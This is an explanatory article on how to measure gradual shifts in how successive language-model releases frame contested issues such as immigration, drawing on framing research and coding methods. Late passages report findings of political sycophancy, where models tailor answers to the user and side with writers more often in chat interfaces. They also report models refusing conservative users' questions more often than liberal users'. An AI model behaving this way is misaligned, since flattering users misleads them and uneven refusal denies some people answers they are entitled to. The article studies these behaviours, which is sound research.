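# Measuring gradual drift in how language models frame contested issues across versions

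## What framing drift is and how it differs from a change of stance

Framing drift is a lasting change, built up over several releases, in how a language model presents an issue. Later releases may put a different consideration first, use a different word for the people concerned, or attribute the problem to someone else. The model's stated position, or stance, may stay the same. Most research on the politics of language models has dealt with positions, such as whether a model leans left or right. The terms for describing framing come from communication research and political science, where scholars have studied framing in newspapers and speeches for decades.

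Take an invented example. A company has published five releases of one model, A to E, and an evaluator asks each release whether people who live in the country without legal status should be able to become citizens. Release A, the oldest, answers:

> People disagree about this. Deportation separates undocumented parents from children who have grown up here, and the fear of it keeps families from seeking help. Supporters say a path to citizenship would end that fear. Others worry about the cost to public services. The choice depends on which values you put first.

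Release E, the newest, answers:

> People disagree about this. Illegal entry adds to the cost of schools and hospitals, and local taxpayers pay much of it. Opponents say an amnesty would invite more people to break the law. Others worry about the families that deportation would separate. The choice depends on which values you put first.

A stance is the position a text expresses for or against a proposal. Neither answer takes a side, so the two releases do not differ in stance. If release A had favoured citizenship and release E had opposed it, the evaluator would have found a stance flip, which is a change from one side of a question to the other between two versions.

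The vocabulary did change, from "undocumented" and "path to citizenship" in release A's answer to "illegal" and "amnesty" in release E's. Merolla, Ramakrishnan and Haynes (2013), in *"Illegal," "Undocumented," or "Unauthorized"*, describe how liberal advocates in American politics campaigned for the first pair of terms while conservatives insisted on the second.

The emphasis also changed, that is, how much space each consideration gets and how early it appears. Both answers mention separated families and public cost, but release A gives 31 words to families and their fear, then 8 to cost. Release E opens with 17 words on cost, adds 12 on law-breaking, and mentions the families last, in 9 words.

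### Frames

Vocabulary and emphasis matter here mainly because they build frames. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the definition that best suits an evaluator's purpose. On this account, a writer frames an issue by picking out certain parts of it and making those parts salient, so that the text promotes a certain definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. A writer can make a point salient by placing it early, repeating it, or tying it to symbols the audience already knows.

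The two invented answers come apart on all four of Entman's functions:

| Function | Release A | Release E |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Families live in fear of separation | Schools and hospitals bear extra costs |
| Cause | Deportation | Illegal entry |
| Judgement | Implied: parents and children suffer | Implied: newcomers broke the law and others pay |
| Remedy | A path to citizenship | None, though amnesty would make things worse |

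A reader of release A would blame the state's enforcement policy, while a reader of release E would blame the migrants. The last row has a blank, but a frame need not perform all four functions. Entman argued that what a frame leaves out may guide an audience as much as what it includes. Neither answer mentions, for instance, employers who hire workers without papers.

Entman's remarks on journalism suggest that an answer can give both sides and still have a frame. Reporters, he says, can follow the rules of objectivity and yet convey one dominant frame, because scattering a few opposing facts through a story does not challenge the frame that organizes it. Each invented answer has this structure, with one short sentence for the other side near the end.

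People also change frames without changing sides. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, recounts a finding by Gamson and Modigliani about American opponents of affirmative action. Over time, these opponents moved from asking whether African Americans had earned special rights to asking whether it was fair to sacrifice the rights of whites, but they opposed the policy throughout. Conversely, a model could keep framing legalization in terms of public cost but move from opposing it to supporting it, on the ground that legal workers pay more tax.

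### Why framing can matter when the stance is constant

Druckman distinguishes two kinds of framing effect. Equivalence framing presents the same facts in different but logically equivalent words, such as 5% unemployment and 95% employment. Emphasis framing directs attention to different, potentially relevant considerations. For example, people's opinion of a proposed Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether they hear about free speech or public safety, both of which are reasonable to consider.

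The best-known experiment on equivalence framing is by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked 152 students to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain program. Another 155 students got the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under one program, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain program, although saving 200 of the 600 people means that the other 400 die.

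Merolla and colleagues tested emphasis framing on immigration policy, the subject of the invented example. In an online survey in November 2007, they asked 2,188 people about it and varied the wording at random. Average support for one proposal was lower by 17% of the full width of the scale when it was described as giving immigrants "amnesty" rather than an opportunity to eventually become legal citizens. For another proposal, to give legal status to certain high school graduates, adding a few words to say that these immigrants had come as young children raised support by 9% of the scale.

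The same survey also varied the label for the immigrants: "illegal", "undocumented" or "unauthorized". Merolla and colleagues treated these labels as equivalent, since all three refer to people without legal status. The choice of label made a negligible difference across the whole sample, but immigrants and their children reacted against "illegal" and became more supportive of legalization. An evaluator might conclude that a model's drift from "undocumented" to "illegal" is harmless.

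In 2013 the Associated Press, a news agency whose copy many American outlets reprint, stopped using "illegal immigrant". Djourelova's *Media persuasion through slanted language* found that the number of articles with the phrase then fell by 28% in outlets that relied on the agency, relative to other outlets. According to the published version of the study, *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, people whose local media carried the change became significantly less supportive of restrictive immigration policies. These results probably differ from the survey results because the survey respondents saw a label only within a single questionnaire, while newspaper readers were exposed to the change in wording for months. Someone who regularly puts political questions to the same chatbot is closer to the newspaper reader, though neither study involved a chatbot.

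*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were small in the more realistic studies, where people met competing frames. An answer that presents both sides is a mild form of such competition, so the evidence points to modest effects on any one reader. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences anybody, because salience also depends on readers' existing ideas.

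Framing may also change people's reasons for an opinion without changing the opinion itself, and a count of opinions would not show this. Druckman describes work by Kinder and Sanders in which white Americans opposed affirmative action under both of the frames mentioned earlier. Their opposition rested largely on racial considerations such as prejudice under the "undeserved advantage" frame, but on the threat they saw to their own interests under the "reverse discrimination" frame.

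### What counts as a version

Before blaming a difference on a new release, an evaluator has to know which version produced each answer. A version is one identifiable release of a model. The cleanest kind is a dated snapshot, which the company promises not to alter, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 snapshot gpt-4-0314. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes the company's promise from 2023 that for such a pinned model "we won't make changes that impact the outputs". Outsiders have to trust that OpenAI keeps this promise. Snapshots also disappear. In May 2026, OpenAI added two chat models, gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest, to its list of models due for withdrawal, *Deprecations* (2026).

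A moving alias is a fixed name that a company assigns to different models over time. One example is OpenAI's chat-latest. OpenAI updated it on October 7 and again on November 24, when it gave notice in its *Changelog* (2026) that the underlying model would change regularly. OpenAI also changed the alias's definition, from the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT in June to the latest model available to paying subscribers by October. Someone who sent the same question to chat-latest in June and again in December would have compared different models. Confusingly, OpenAI also calls this alias a snapshot.

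The consumer chatbot, which is what most people actually use, has more moving parts than the model:

- The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation. A new line in it about sensitive topics could reorder an answer on immigration overnight.
- Routing is the automatic choice of which model handles a request. If the rules change, the same question may go to a different model.
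- Search adds web pages to the material from which the model composes its answer. Had release E been searching the web in a week of headlines about hospital budgets, cost might have come first for that reason alone.
- Some chatbots also draw on what they have stored about the user.

Companies can change these parts while keeping the same underlying model. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI offered several existing models in separately named healthcare configurations, with added software for clinical questions and a search index restricted to medical sources. Companies can also change policy separately. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 18 revision to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. Among other changes, the revision clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises, which many questions about immigration contain. The notes give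 the date of the new text, but answers may have changed on a different date.

### Drift, steps and noise

Release A will usually give two different answers if asked the same question twice, because language models normally choose their words with some randomness. One answer may open with family separation and the next with the history of immigration law. These fluctuations, which don't last, are called noise. The noise floor is how much a single version's answers differ from one another, and a difference between two versions means little unless it is larger than that.

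Gradual drift lasts and accumulates over several releases. In the invented series, each release from B to E would lead with public cost slightly more often than the one before. A step change also lasts, but it happens in a single release. Releases A, B and C would answer alike, then release D would switch to putting cost first, and release E would do the same.

An evaluator needs answers from the releases between A and E to tell which of these happened, because the end points are the same in both cases. Whether a change looks gradual also depends on how closely one looks. A dated snapshot does not change after its release, so drift across snapshots is a series of small steps in the same direction. With a moving alias or a consumer chatbot, a step can happen on any day.

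### Why agreement scores can miss it

The usual political test of a language model is a questionnaire. The evaluator presents a statement, such as "Immigrants without legal status should be able to become citizens", and the model picks a point on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. This catches stance flips well, and the scores are easy to compare across versions. But in the invented example, releases A and E would both choose the midpoint, so the evaluator would report that the model had not changed.

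A questionnaire's statements already frame the issue through their vocabulary and the considerations they raise, so the model's answers don't show which terms and considerations it would have chosen. The framing also affects the score. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of questions with the same substance but different politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Swapping the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs among seven open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) and in 4.2% among three closed models. The experiment did not compare successive releases, but it shows that a questionnaire records a model's response to one framing of an issue.

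The answer format matters as well. *MillStone* (2025), a study of how models respond to arguments, cites Röttger and colleagues' finding that models' political answers are highly sensitive to whether the evaluator forces a multiple choice or lets the model write freely. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the small model Mistral7B had the highest gender bias score of the models tested (16.4%) when it had to pick from fixed options, and the lowest (1.4%) when it answered in its own words. Some of that drop may come from the software that sorted the free answers, which tended to label doubtful cases "unknown".

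Even with free-text answers, an evaluator who reduces each answer to a stance score will miss changes in framing, so it helps to score framing separately. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a study of models that tailor their politics to the user, uses several language models to judge other models' answers. The judges place each answer on a stance scale from −10 to 10. They also record, yes or no, whether the answer uses loaded contrasts or hedges only one side's claims, omits one side's facts or arguments, ignores trade-offs, or moralizes beyond the evidence. An answer could therefore score zero for stance and still be flagged for its framing.

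## Deciding what to count: frame analysis in communication research

To score framing separately from stance, an evaluator must first decide what to look for in each answer. Communication researchers have faced the same decision with newspapers and television and have not settled on one method. Some read a few texts closely and describe what they find. Others write a codebook, a set of rules for deciding which frames a text contains. Readers called coders apply the rules, and the researchers count the results. The choice of codes limits what drift an evaluator can find, because a change that no code covers will not show up in the counts.

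### Close reading, word rules and codebooks

Close reading needs no list of frames. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) calls it the hermeneutic approach, following a 2008 classification by the communication researchers Matthes and Kohring. The researcher studies a small number of texts in depth and states how their own standpoint shapes the reading. A close reader of the two invented answers might notice that both begin with an act where one would expect a person. In release A, deportation separates parents from children. In release E, illegal entry adds to the cost of schools. Neither sentence says who acts, although the act is the state's in release A and the migrants' in release E, and few codebooks would have a code for this pattern.

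Another researcher cannot easily retrace this method's steps from the text to the conclusion. An evaluator who follows five releases has to make the same judgement hundreds of times, and a method this personal will not produce consistent results. It is more useful at the start, for finding frames worth counting.

At the other extreme, a researcher can tie each frame to particular words, for example by counting every mention of "amnesty" towards a law-breaking frame. Anyone who applies this rule will get the same result. But the rule would also count an answer that warns readers against the word "amnesty", and it would miss an answer that frames the issue as law-breaking in other words.

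The usual compromise is to read a sample, write down the frames in a codebook, and have coders apply it to the rest. Kunjar and colleagues did this for 3,314 American news articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Their coders went back and forth between the text, their own interpretation and one another's. The work is slow and expensive, and coders have to learn the subject before they can do it well. Language models can do some of the coding, but their accuracy varies by task.

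### Frames for one issue and frames for any issue

A researcher can tailor a codebook's frames to a single issue. Gamson and Modigliani (1989) did this for the American debate on nuclear power and called what they found "packages". A package is a set of ideas, images and arguments so closely linked that one phrase can call up the whole set. *The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015) gives the slogan "war on terror" as an example. The word "amnesty" in release E's answer may work the same way. Readers who know American politics can supply the rest of the argument: these people broke the law, legal status would reward them for it, and more would follow.

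Packages capture a lot of detail, but the ones for nuclear power can't be used to code answers about immigration. To find out whether a model has begun to stress public cost when it discusses prisons or health care, an evaluator needs generic frames, which fit any issue. In a 2000 study of Dutch news, Semetko and Valkenburg used five: conflict, human interest, economic consequences, morality and the attribution of responsibility. Their coders answered a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about each story.

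Another generic scheme comes from Iyengar's research on television news. It separates episodic frames, which present a particular person or event, from thematic frames, which present wider conditions. *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2014) summarizes his findings on poverty. People who saw stories about unemployed individuals were more likely to blame poverty on personal failings, while people who saw stories about national unemployment rates were more likely to blame the government or other outside forces. A model that drifted from statistics towards anecdotes could therefore lead readers to put more blame on individuals, even if it still discussed the same issue.

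Matthes and Kohring proposed that coders record the parts of a frame that Entman listed (the problem, the cause, the judgement and the remedy) rather than look for whole frames. They reasoned that people can answer small, concrete questions more reliably than they can recognize something as abstract as a frame. A statistical program then groups the texts that combine these parts in similar ways, and the researcher treats each group as a frame.

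In the invented series, many of release E's answers might form a group in which public cost is the problem, illegal entry is the cause and the newcomers are at fault. The evaluator would not need to think of this frame beforehand. But the method is awkward for following a model over time, because the groups depend on every text in the collection. Adding a release F could change the groups and therefore the figures for release A. The analyst also has to decide how many groups to keep.

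### Fifteen dimensions for any policy issue

The Policy Frames Codebook is meant to provide both detail and comparability. It has 14 broad dimensions, such as Economics, plus a category called Other. Boydstun and colleagues drafted a list from a brainstorming session and a random sample of news stories and blog posts. They tried it on front pages, television news, blogs and tweets, revised it after criticism from colleagues, and tested it again. Researchers can use the dimensions alone or nest the frames of a particular issue inside them. For example, the 2014 paper places both "We should open our doors to those in need" and "Immigrants weaken the moral fiber of our society" under Morality.

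The current edition, by Boydstun, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Frames Codebook*, is 44 pages long, much of it rules for particular issues. On immigration, it directs coders roughly as follows:

| Dimension | What coders would mark in a text about immigration |
|---|---|
| Economics | Jobs, taxes, whether legal status would cost the public money |
| Capacity and Resources | Crowded schools, visa backlogs |
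| Morality and Ethics | Religious or humanitarian duty |
| Fairness and Equality | Discrimination against immigrants |
| Legality, Constitutionality and Jurisdiction | Amnesty, asylum, visas, court hearings |
| Crime and Punishment | Unauthorized crossings, raids, deportations |
| Security and Defense | Border patrols, walls, terrorism |
| Health and Safety | Refugees, deaths at the border, families and children |
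| Quality of Life | Daily fear of deportation, benefits, the possibility of citizenship |
| Cultural Identity | Learning English, demographic change |
| Public Sentiment | Polls, protests |
| Political Factors and Implications | Parties, votes, lobbying |
| Policy Description, Prescription and Evaluation | Proposed reforms and whether they would work |
| External Regulation and Reputation | Criticism from foreign governments |
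| Other | Anything else |

Coders mark every dimension they find, and one sentence can have several. They then choose a primary frame for the whole text, the one most likely to stick in the audience's mind. They code tone separately by imagining a staunch supporter and a staunch opponent of the policy and asking which of the two would be pleased to see the article.

Under these rules, Release A's invented answer would get four codes: Health and Safety for the parents and children, Crime and Punishment for deportation, Quality of Life for the fear and the path to citizenship, and Economics for the cost to services. Release E's answer would get Economics, Crime and Punishment, Health and Safety, and Legality for the word "amnesty". Three of the four codes are the same, so a simple checklist would show little change.

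The primary frame shows the difference better. It would be Health and Safety or Quality of Life for release A and Economics for release E. Tone would probably differ too, since supporters of legalization would like release A's answer more than release E's, although neither answer takes a side.

But both answers receive the code Crime and Punishment, release A's because it describes what the state does to families and release E's because it describes migrants breaking the law. The code stays the same even though the blame has moved from the state to migrants.

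### How far coders agree

The largest test of these dimensions is the Media Frames Corpus, a collection of hand-labelled articles from 13 national American newspapers. The first version covers immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage, mostly from 1990 to 2012. Nineteen undergraduates highlighted each passage that suggested a dimension and then chose a primary frame for the article. They first labelled 4,113 articles on immigration and 4,077 on smoking, usually with one coder per article. They then labelled 6,298 articles on same-sex marriage and, finally, 5,549 on immigration, including the earlier ones. By then almost every article had two coders, who worked independently.

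Card and colleagues print a Denver Post editorial with two coders' labels side by side. The labels differ in places, though neither reading is clearly wrong. Both coders marked the same passages as economic, but one labelled the opening paragraph, on critics of illegal immigration, as a policy prescription and the other as public opinion. The second coder also marked a reference to the capacity of public services that the first had not.

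An evaluator needs to know how much coders disagree before trusting counts made from such labels. Raw agreement, the share of texts to which two coders give the same label, overstates how reliably they label because coders also agree by chance. Two people who each marked a frame in one answer out of ten at random would still agree on 82% of the answers on average, mostly because both left it unmarked.

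Krippendorff's alpha corrects for luck:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the coders had assigned the same labels at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The measure also works with more than two coders and with missing labels.

Suppose two coders read 100 answers from the invented series and decide whether each contains a public-cost frame. They disagree on 10 answers, so raw agreement is 90% and Dₒ is 0.10. Of their 200 codings, 40 are "present" and 160 are "absent". The probability that two codings drawn at random differ is 2 × (40/200) × (160/199), or about 0.32. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.32, or about 0.69.

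Krippendorff's rule of thumb is to rely on codes with an alpha of at least 0.80, which 90% agreement barely meets, and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80.

Alpha also depends on how common the frame is. If the same two coders still disagreed on 10 answers, alpha would be 0.80 if the frame were present in half of all codings, but only 0.12 if it were present in 6%. This is a problem for measuring drift, because a new frame is rare when it first appears. The evaluator can pool answers from all releases to calculate alpha, but should also report the number of disagreements in each release.

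*Generalizability of Media Frames* (Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues, 2025) reports that agreement on the primary frame in the Media Frames Corpus never rose above 0.70. Coders in the third stage, who had more mature guidelines and got more feedback, agreed significantly more on the immigration articles than a largely different group had on the same articles in the first stage. Agreement on which passages to highlight was much lower, between 0.08 and 0.23 on a version of alpha for passages. Card and colleagues consider that measure too harsh, since the codebook gives little guidance on where a passage should begin and end.

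The coders' habits matter even more for a study of change. Coders' averages ranged from 2.0 to 3.7 frames per article. If the coder with the lowest average had read all of release A's answers and the coder with the highest had read all of release E's, the model would seem to have nearly doubled its number of frames. If the same people had coded release A in their first week and release E in their tenth, their growing experience could look like drift. The evaluator can avoid both mistakes by mixing the releases and giving every coder some answers from each.

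### Two studies of slow change in human texts

Baumgartner, De Boef and Boydstun used a codebook to follow one issue through 46 years of news coverage. Their 2008 book, *The Decline of the Death Penalty and the Discovery of Innocence*, describes how the American debate on capital punishment turned to the risk of executing innocent people. According to the chapter on method, *The Shifting Terms of Debate*, they took every item listed under "capital punishment" in the printed index of the New York Times from 1960 to 2005, which gave them 3,939 abstracts of a few sentences each. Two coders noted which of 65 arguments each abstract contained. The arguments belonged to seven dimensions: efficacy, morality, cost, constitutionality, fairness, mode of execution and international issues.

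The researchers reported raw agreement of about 98% on the dimension and 92% on the argument. They did not report alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. The correction would probably be small, because coders choosing among many categories agree by luck much less often than coders answering yes or no.

They also defined every argument without reference to a specific time or person. There is no code for Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City, although he was in the news for years. Each argument could, at least in theory, have appeared in 1960 as easily as in 2005, so a rise in one of them was real and not a product of the coding scheme.

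Over the whole period, constitutionality was the most common theme, with 1,467 stories, and morality had 622. Fairness, which includes innocence, hardly appeared before the 1980s. It began to grow in 1983 and reached 135 stories in 2000, more than half of the newspaper's 235 death penalty stories that year. In *The Decline of the Death Penalty*, a later chapter on the same data, Baumgartner, Linn and Boydstun note that most Americans still supported the death penalty on moral grounds. The innocence frame was about whether courts could apply the penalty without mistakes, rather than whether it was moral.

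To count the innocence frame, the researchers combined claims of innocence, problems with evidence, flaws in the justice system and descriptions of the defendant. The Times had run such stories since at least 1960, but typically fewer than ten a year until the mid-1980s. The number of exonerations cannot explain the surge, because coverage of each exonerated person also increased. People exonerated between 1973 and 1991 received an average of three stories each in major American newspapers, while those exonerated between 1999 and 2005 received 40.

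One of the simplest and most informative codes was whether an abstract mentioned anything about the victim or the defendant. Coders needed almost no judgement to apply it. Among the stories with a clear tone, 64% of those that mentioned the victim favoured the death penalty, compared with only 27% of those that mentioned the defendant. Victims got more attention than defendants until 1993, after which defendants got more. An evaluator could similarly record whether an answer on immigration mentions children, taxpayers, employers or border officers.

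Coding abstracts captured each article's main points but missed its wording and the order of those points, which are two of the things that drift in the invented series. Model answers are short enough to code in full.

The second study covers a longer period and the same issue as the invented example. *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches* (Card, Chang and colleagues, 2022) exam.ines how American politicians have talked about immigration since 1880, using about 200,000 speeches in Congress and 5,000 presidential communications. *Immigrants and their children assimilate into US society and the US economy*, an article that retells the study, describes the procedure. The researchers picked out the speeches about immigration from more than 8 million congressional speeches. People labelled a sample as positive, negative or neutral, and a language model then applied the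 same labels to the rest.

Until about 1945, speeches were mostly negative, and equally so in both parties. They became much more positive between 1945 and 1965, and have remained so on average. But the average hides that Republicans have steadily become more negative relative to Democrats over the past 50 years. Similarly, a model's average answer could stay the same while its answers grew more sympathetic for users who write "undocumented" and less sympathetic for users who write "illegal".

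Labeling a text positive or negative captures its tone more than its framing, so Card and colleagues also compared frames, including a positive one about families and a negative one about crime. The use of these frames diverged over time, between the parties, and between European and non-European immigrant groups. The difference between immigrant groups is a reason for evaluators to ask about immigrants from several countries. A model might keep using the family frame for Ukrainians but stop using it for Hondurans, and a question about immigrants in general would not show this.

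### Disputes about what the codes measure

Researchers still do not agree on what a frame is. Boydstun and colleagues call the definition "notoriously slippery". Most researchers start from Entman's definition, but Cacciatore and colleagues have argued for restricting the term to equivalence framing, where only the wording changes. On that view, the switch from "undocumented" to "illegal" in the invented series would be framing, and the move from families to public cost would be a change of content. Kunjar and colleagues reply that journalists do much more than reword identical facts, so a strict definition would leave out most of what they do. It would also leave out most of what a model does when it composes a whole answer. An evaluator can study both kinds of change, but should report them separately so that readers who use the narrower definition can find the results on wording alone.

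The opposite complaint about the broad dimensions is that they are hardly frames at all. "Economics" suggests none of Entman's four parts and could just as well be a topic. Field, Kliger and colleagues (2018), in *Framing and Agenda-setting in Russian News*, point out that two politicians may both use the economic frame when one says that immigrants create jobs by starting companies and the other says that they take jobs from citizens.

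There is evidence that coarse, generic frames hide real differences. Daffara and colleagues describe a study in which Mendelsohn, Budak and Jurgens analysed texts about migration. The generic frame "cultural identity" was only slightly more common in liberal texts than in conservative ones. When the researchers divided it in two, liberals favoured a frame in which immigrants bring cultural diversity, while conservatives favoured one in which immigrants threaten national cohesion. A model could switch from one to the other over five releases without changing the count of "cultural identity".

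Matthes and Kohring use the term "coder frames" for frames that come from the coder's expectations and not from the text. A coder who believes that the company has moved its model to the right may find more talk of public cost in release E because they are looking for it. High agreement doesn't rule this out if both coders share the expectation. Removing the release names before coding helps, though the coders may still guess them. Using coders with different politics also helps, as does keeping their labels separate instead of merging them. Card and colleagues regard some disagreement as useful information, because different readers take different things from the same article.

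A codebook can also work poorly on news from another country. The Policy Frames Codebook was developed from American news, and Daffara and colleagues tested it on 300 short articles about politics and economics from a Brazilian news site. Their coders were two master's students, one Brazilian and one Portuguese, who met after each round to discuss difficult cases. The final alpha for the primary frame was 0.78, though, which was higher than in the American corpus.

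Part of that success came from the coders' tendency to fall back on a general dimension such as Economics when a Brazilian issue did not fit, since two people can agree more easily on a general label. They never chose Cultural Identity as a primary frame, and they used six other dimensions fewer than 20 times each. Some guidelines did not help, such as the US border examples under Security and Defense. Background knowledge also affected the coding. The Brazilian coder saw an article about raising student scholarships, or *bolsas*, as being about an important policy, while the Portuguese coder connected the word with the stock exchange and chose Economics.

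Daffara and colleagues still conclude that the 15 dimensions are broadly usable abroad, as long as researchers replace the American examples and draw clearer lines between overlapping dimensions. Field and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied the dimensions to 13 years of the Russian newspaper Izvestia. They derived lists of typical words for each dimension from American articles, and the list for politics included "filibuster", a delaying tactic in the US Senate. They translated the lists, used the translations only to find related words in Russian texts, and then discarded the translations. An evaluator who questions the model in several languages should expect to do similar work for each one, or drift in one country's answers may go unnoticed under a catch-all code.

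### A codebook for releases A to E

For the invented series, a sensible choice is to define a few frames specific to immigration and to nest each of them in one of the generic dimensions. Boydstun (2014), in *Issue Framing as a Generalizable Phenomenon*, recommends this structure because it lets researchers follow a frame within one issue and also compare issues with each other. The specific frames show who gets the blame, and the dimensions allow a comparison with the model's answers on, say, prisons. A first version could look like this:

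| Frame | Coders mark it when an answer... | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Family separation | blames enforcement for dividing parents and children | Health and Safety |
| Life in fear | describes how the threat of deportation affects daily life | Quality of Life |
| Public burden | presents immigrants as a cost to taxpayers or services | Economics |
| Economic contribution | presents immigrants as workers, taxpayers or founders of companies | Economics |
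| Rewarding law-breaking | objects that legal status would excuse an offence or encourage more | Crime and Punishment |
| Employers' responsibility | blames companies that hire workers without papers | Crime and Punishment |
| Open | presents the issue in some other way, which the coder describes in a phrase | Decided later |

The two economic frames are separate for the reason Field and colleagues give. Suppose 30% of release A's answers present immigrants as contributors and 10% present them as a burden, with no overlap, and release E reverses these figures. The Economics dimension would be 40% for both releases. The frame about employers is included even though neither sample answer uses it, because an evaluator can report that a model never mentions employers only if someone has checked for such mentions.

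Family separation shows why each frame needs a written rule about what belongs in it. The codebook's rules for immigration put families and children under Health and Safety, but its examples for Morality and Ethics include a mayor who refuses to help in "tearing families apart". Either choice is defensible, as long as the coders make the same one for every release.

The evaluator should fix this list before seeing the answers to be analyzed. Otherwise, the evaluator could notice something striking in release E, write a frame to match it, and then report that the frame has grown. The frames can come from newspaper editorials, campaign material from both sides, and a small set of trial answers that the evaluator excludes from the analysis. These trial answers should come from all five releases. A codebook based on release A alone would describe that release best, and later releases would seem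 to be losing frames when they had only adopted new ones.

No list will anticipate every frame, so the open category has to stay in use throughout. If coders keep writing the same thing there, for instance that immigration makes up for a falling birth rate, the evaluator can make it a separate frame. The coders then have to go back and apply it to every release, starting with A, and the evaluator should report that the frame was added later. Growth in the open category matters even before anyone has named what is in it, because it means that newer releases are presenting immigration in ways the list does not cover.

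## Collecting comparable answers from successive versions

Once the codebook is ready, the evaluator needs answers collected under the same conditions from each version. This is hard because models react to small changes in wording, to the language of the question and to hints about who is asking. Companies also withdraw old versions, so answers not collected in time are usually lost.

### Issues, tasks and wordings

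The evaluator should start by choosing several issues, because results on one issue may not hold for others. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues swapped politically loaded terms in their questions, models' positions moved by 1.10 points on a five-point scale for Gaza and by 1.01 for gun control, but by only 0.28 for immigration. It also helps to include a dispute unrelated to national politics, such as whether a town should build a bypass. If later releases put money first on the bypass question too, the company may have changed the model's general style rather than its treatment of immigration.

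People use chatbots for different kinds of work, and each kind gives a frame a different way to show itself. For the invented series, the evaluator could use four tasks:

- Explain why people disagree about legal status for immigrants. The model chooses the considerations and their order.
- Summarize a fixed news article in 100 words. The facts are the same for every release, so a change must come from what the model keeps and what it drops.
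- Draft a letter to a politician, once in favour of legalization and once against. The task dictates the stance, so only the choice of arguments can drift.
- Compare the two sides' cases. The answer shows how much room each side gets and which comes first.

Each task needs several wordings, because if every release is asked only one question, a change in the answers could be a reaction to a single phrase in it. The wordings should include a plain one ("people who live in the country without legal status"), ones that use each side's preferred terms, and a few that differ only in grammar. They must not change once collection begins.

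### Settings, repeats and records

The most important setting is temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely next word, which makes answers easier to reproduce but can make gradual drift look like a sudden step. Suppose that at the normal setting, release A opens with families in 60% of its answers, release B in 55% and release C in 45%. At temperature zero, A and B might always open with families and C never. It is safer to use the same normal temperature for all releases and ask each question many times. The limit on answer length also has to be the same for all releases, and generous, because a short limit cuts off whatever consideration comes last.

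The evaluator should ask each question in a new conversation, because earlier answers influence later ones. If several releases are still available, the evaluator should question them on the same days, in mixed order. Otherwise, a fault in the service or a change in the search results could affect one release more than another.

With each answer, the evaluator should save:

- the exact name of the model, and the date and time
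- the full prompt, including any system prompt
- the temperature, the length limit and any setting for how long the model reasons
- whether the model could search the web, and which pages it found
- any refusal, error message or incomplete answer.

A company can switch to a differently named model in the middle of a study. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025), an audit with more than 12,000 questions, notes that the search company Perplexity used one model before September 3 and another afterwards. Without this information, a reader might attribute a change in the answers in September to the campaign rather than to the new model.

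Evaluators should record refusals because a model can refuse some groups of users more often than others. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, at first refused 25.5% of the questions that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked on behalf of conservative users and 16.2% of those asked on behalf of liberal users. If a later release refused fewer conservatives, its average answer could change even if its answers to everyone else stayed the same. In the same study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59% of the prompts that described a user. Most of the other responses were general overviews of the issue with no rating. Although a study of stance couldn't use these overviews, an evaluator of framing would want to collect them.

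For that reason, it is better to store full texts than scores. If coders add a frame late, they also need the full texts to look for it in release A, because the old scores don't cover it.

### Dated snapshots and the chatbot people use

The two main places to collect answers are the API, through which software sends requests to a model, and the chat window that the public uses. An evaluator using the API can often choose a dated snapshot, which is better for showing that the model itself changed. Answers from snapshots are weaker evidence of what people read, because the chatbot adds its own instructions, routing and search.

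In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models through both the API and the chatbot interfaces from March to May 2026. Across nine standard tests, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the gap was about as large as the difference between two versions of GPT tested through the API alone.

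The largest gap was on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Each item describes a personal dispute twice, once with the writer in the right and once with the writer in the wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the writer both times 28 points more often in the chat window than through the API. The tests did not measure framing, but a model that sides with users more often in one setting may well adopt their frames more often there too.

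Wang and colleagues tried to imitate the chatbots by using versions of the companies' system prompts that had circulated publicly, but the average absolute gap in accuracy fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature and similar settings did not close the gap either. The researchers could not confirm that both routes led to exactly the same model, so part of the gap may be a difference between models.

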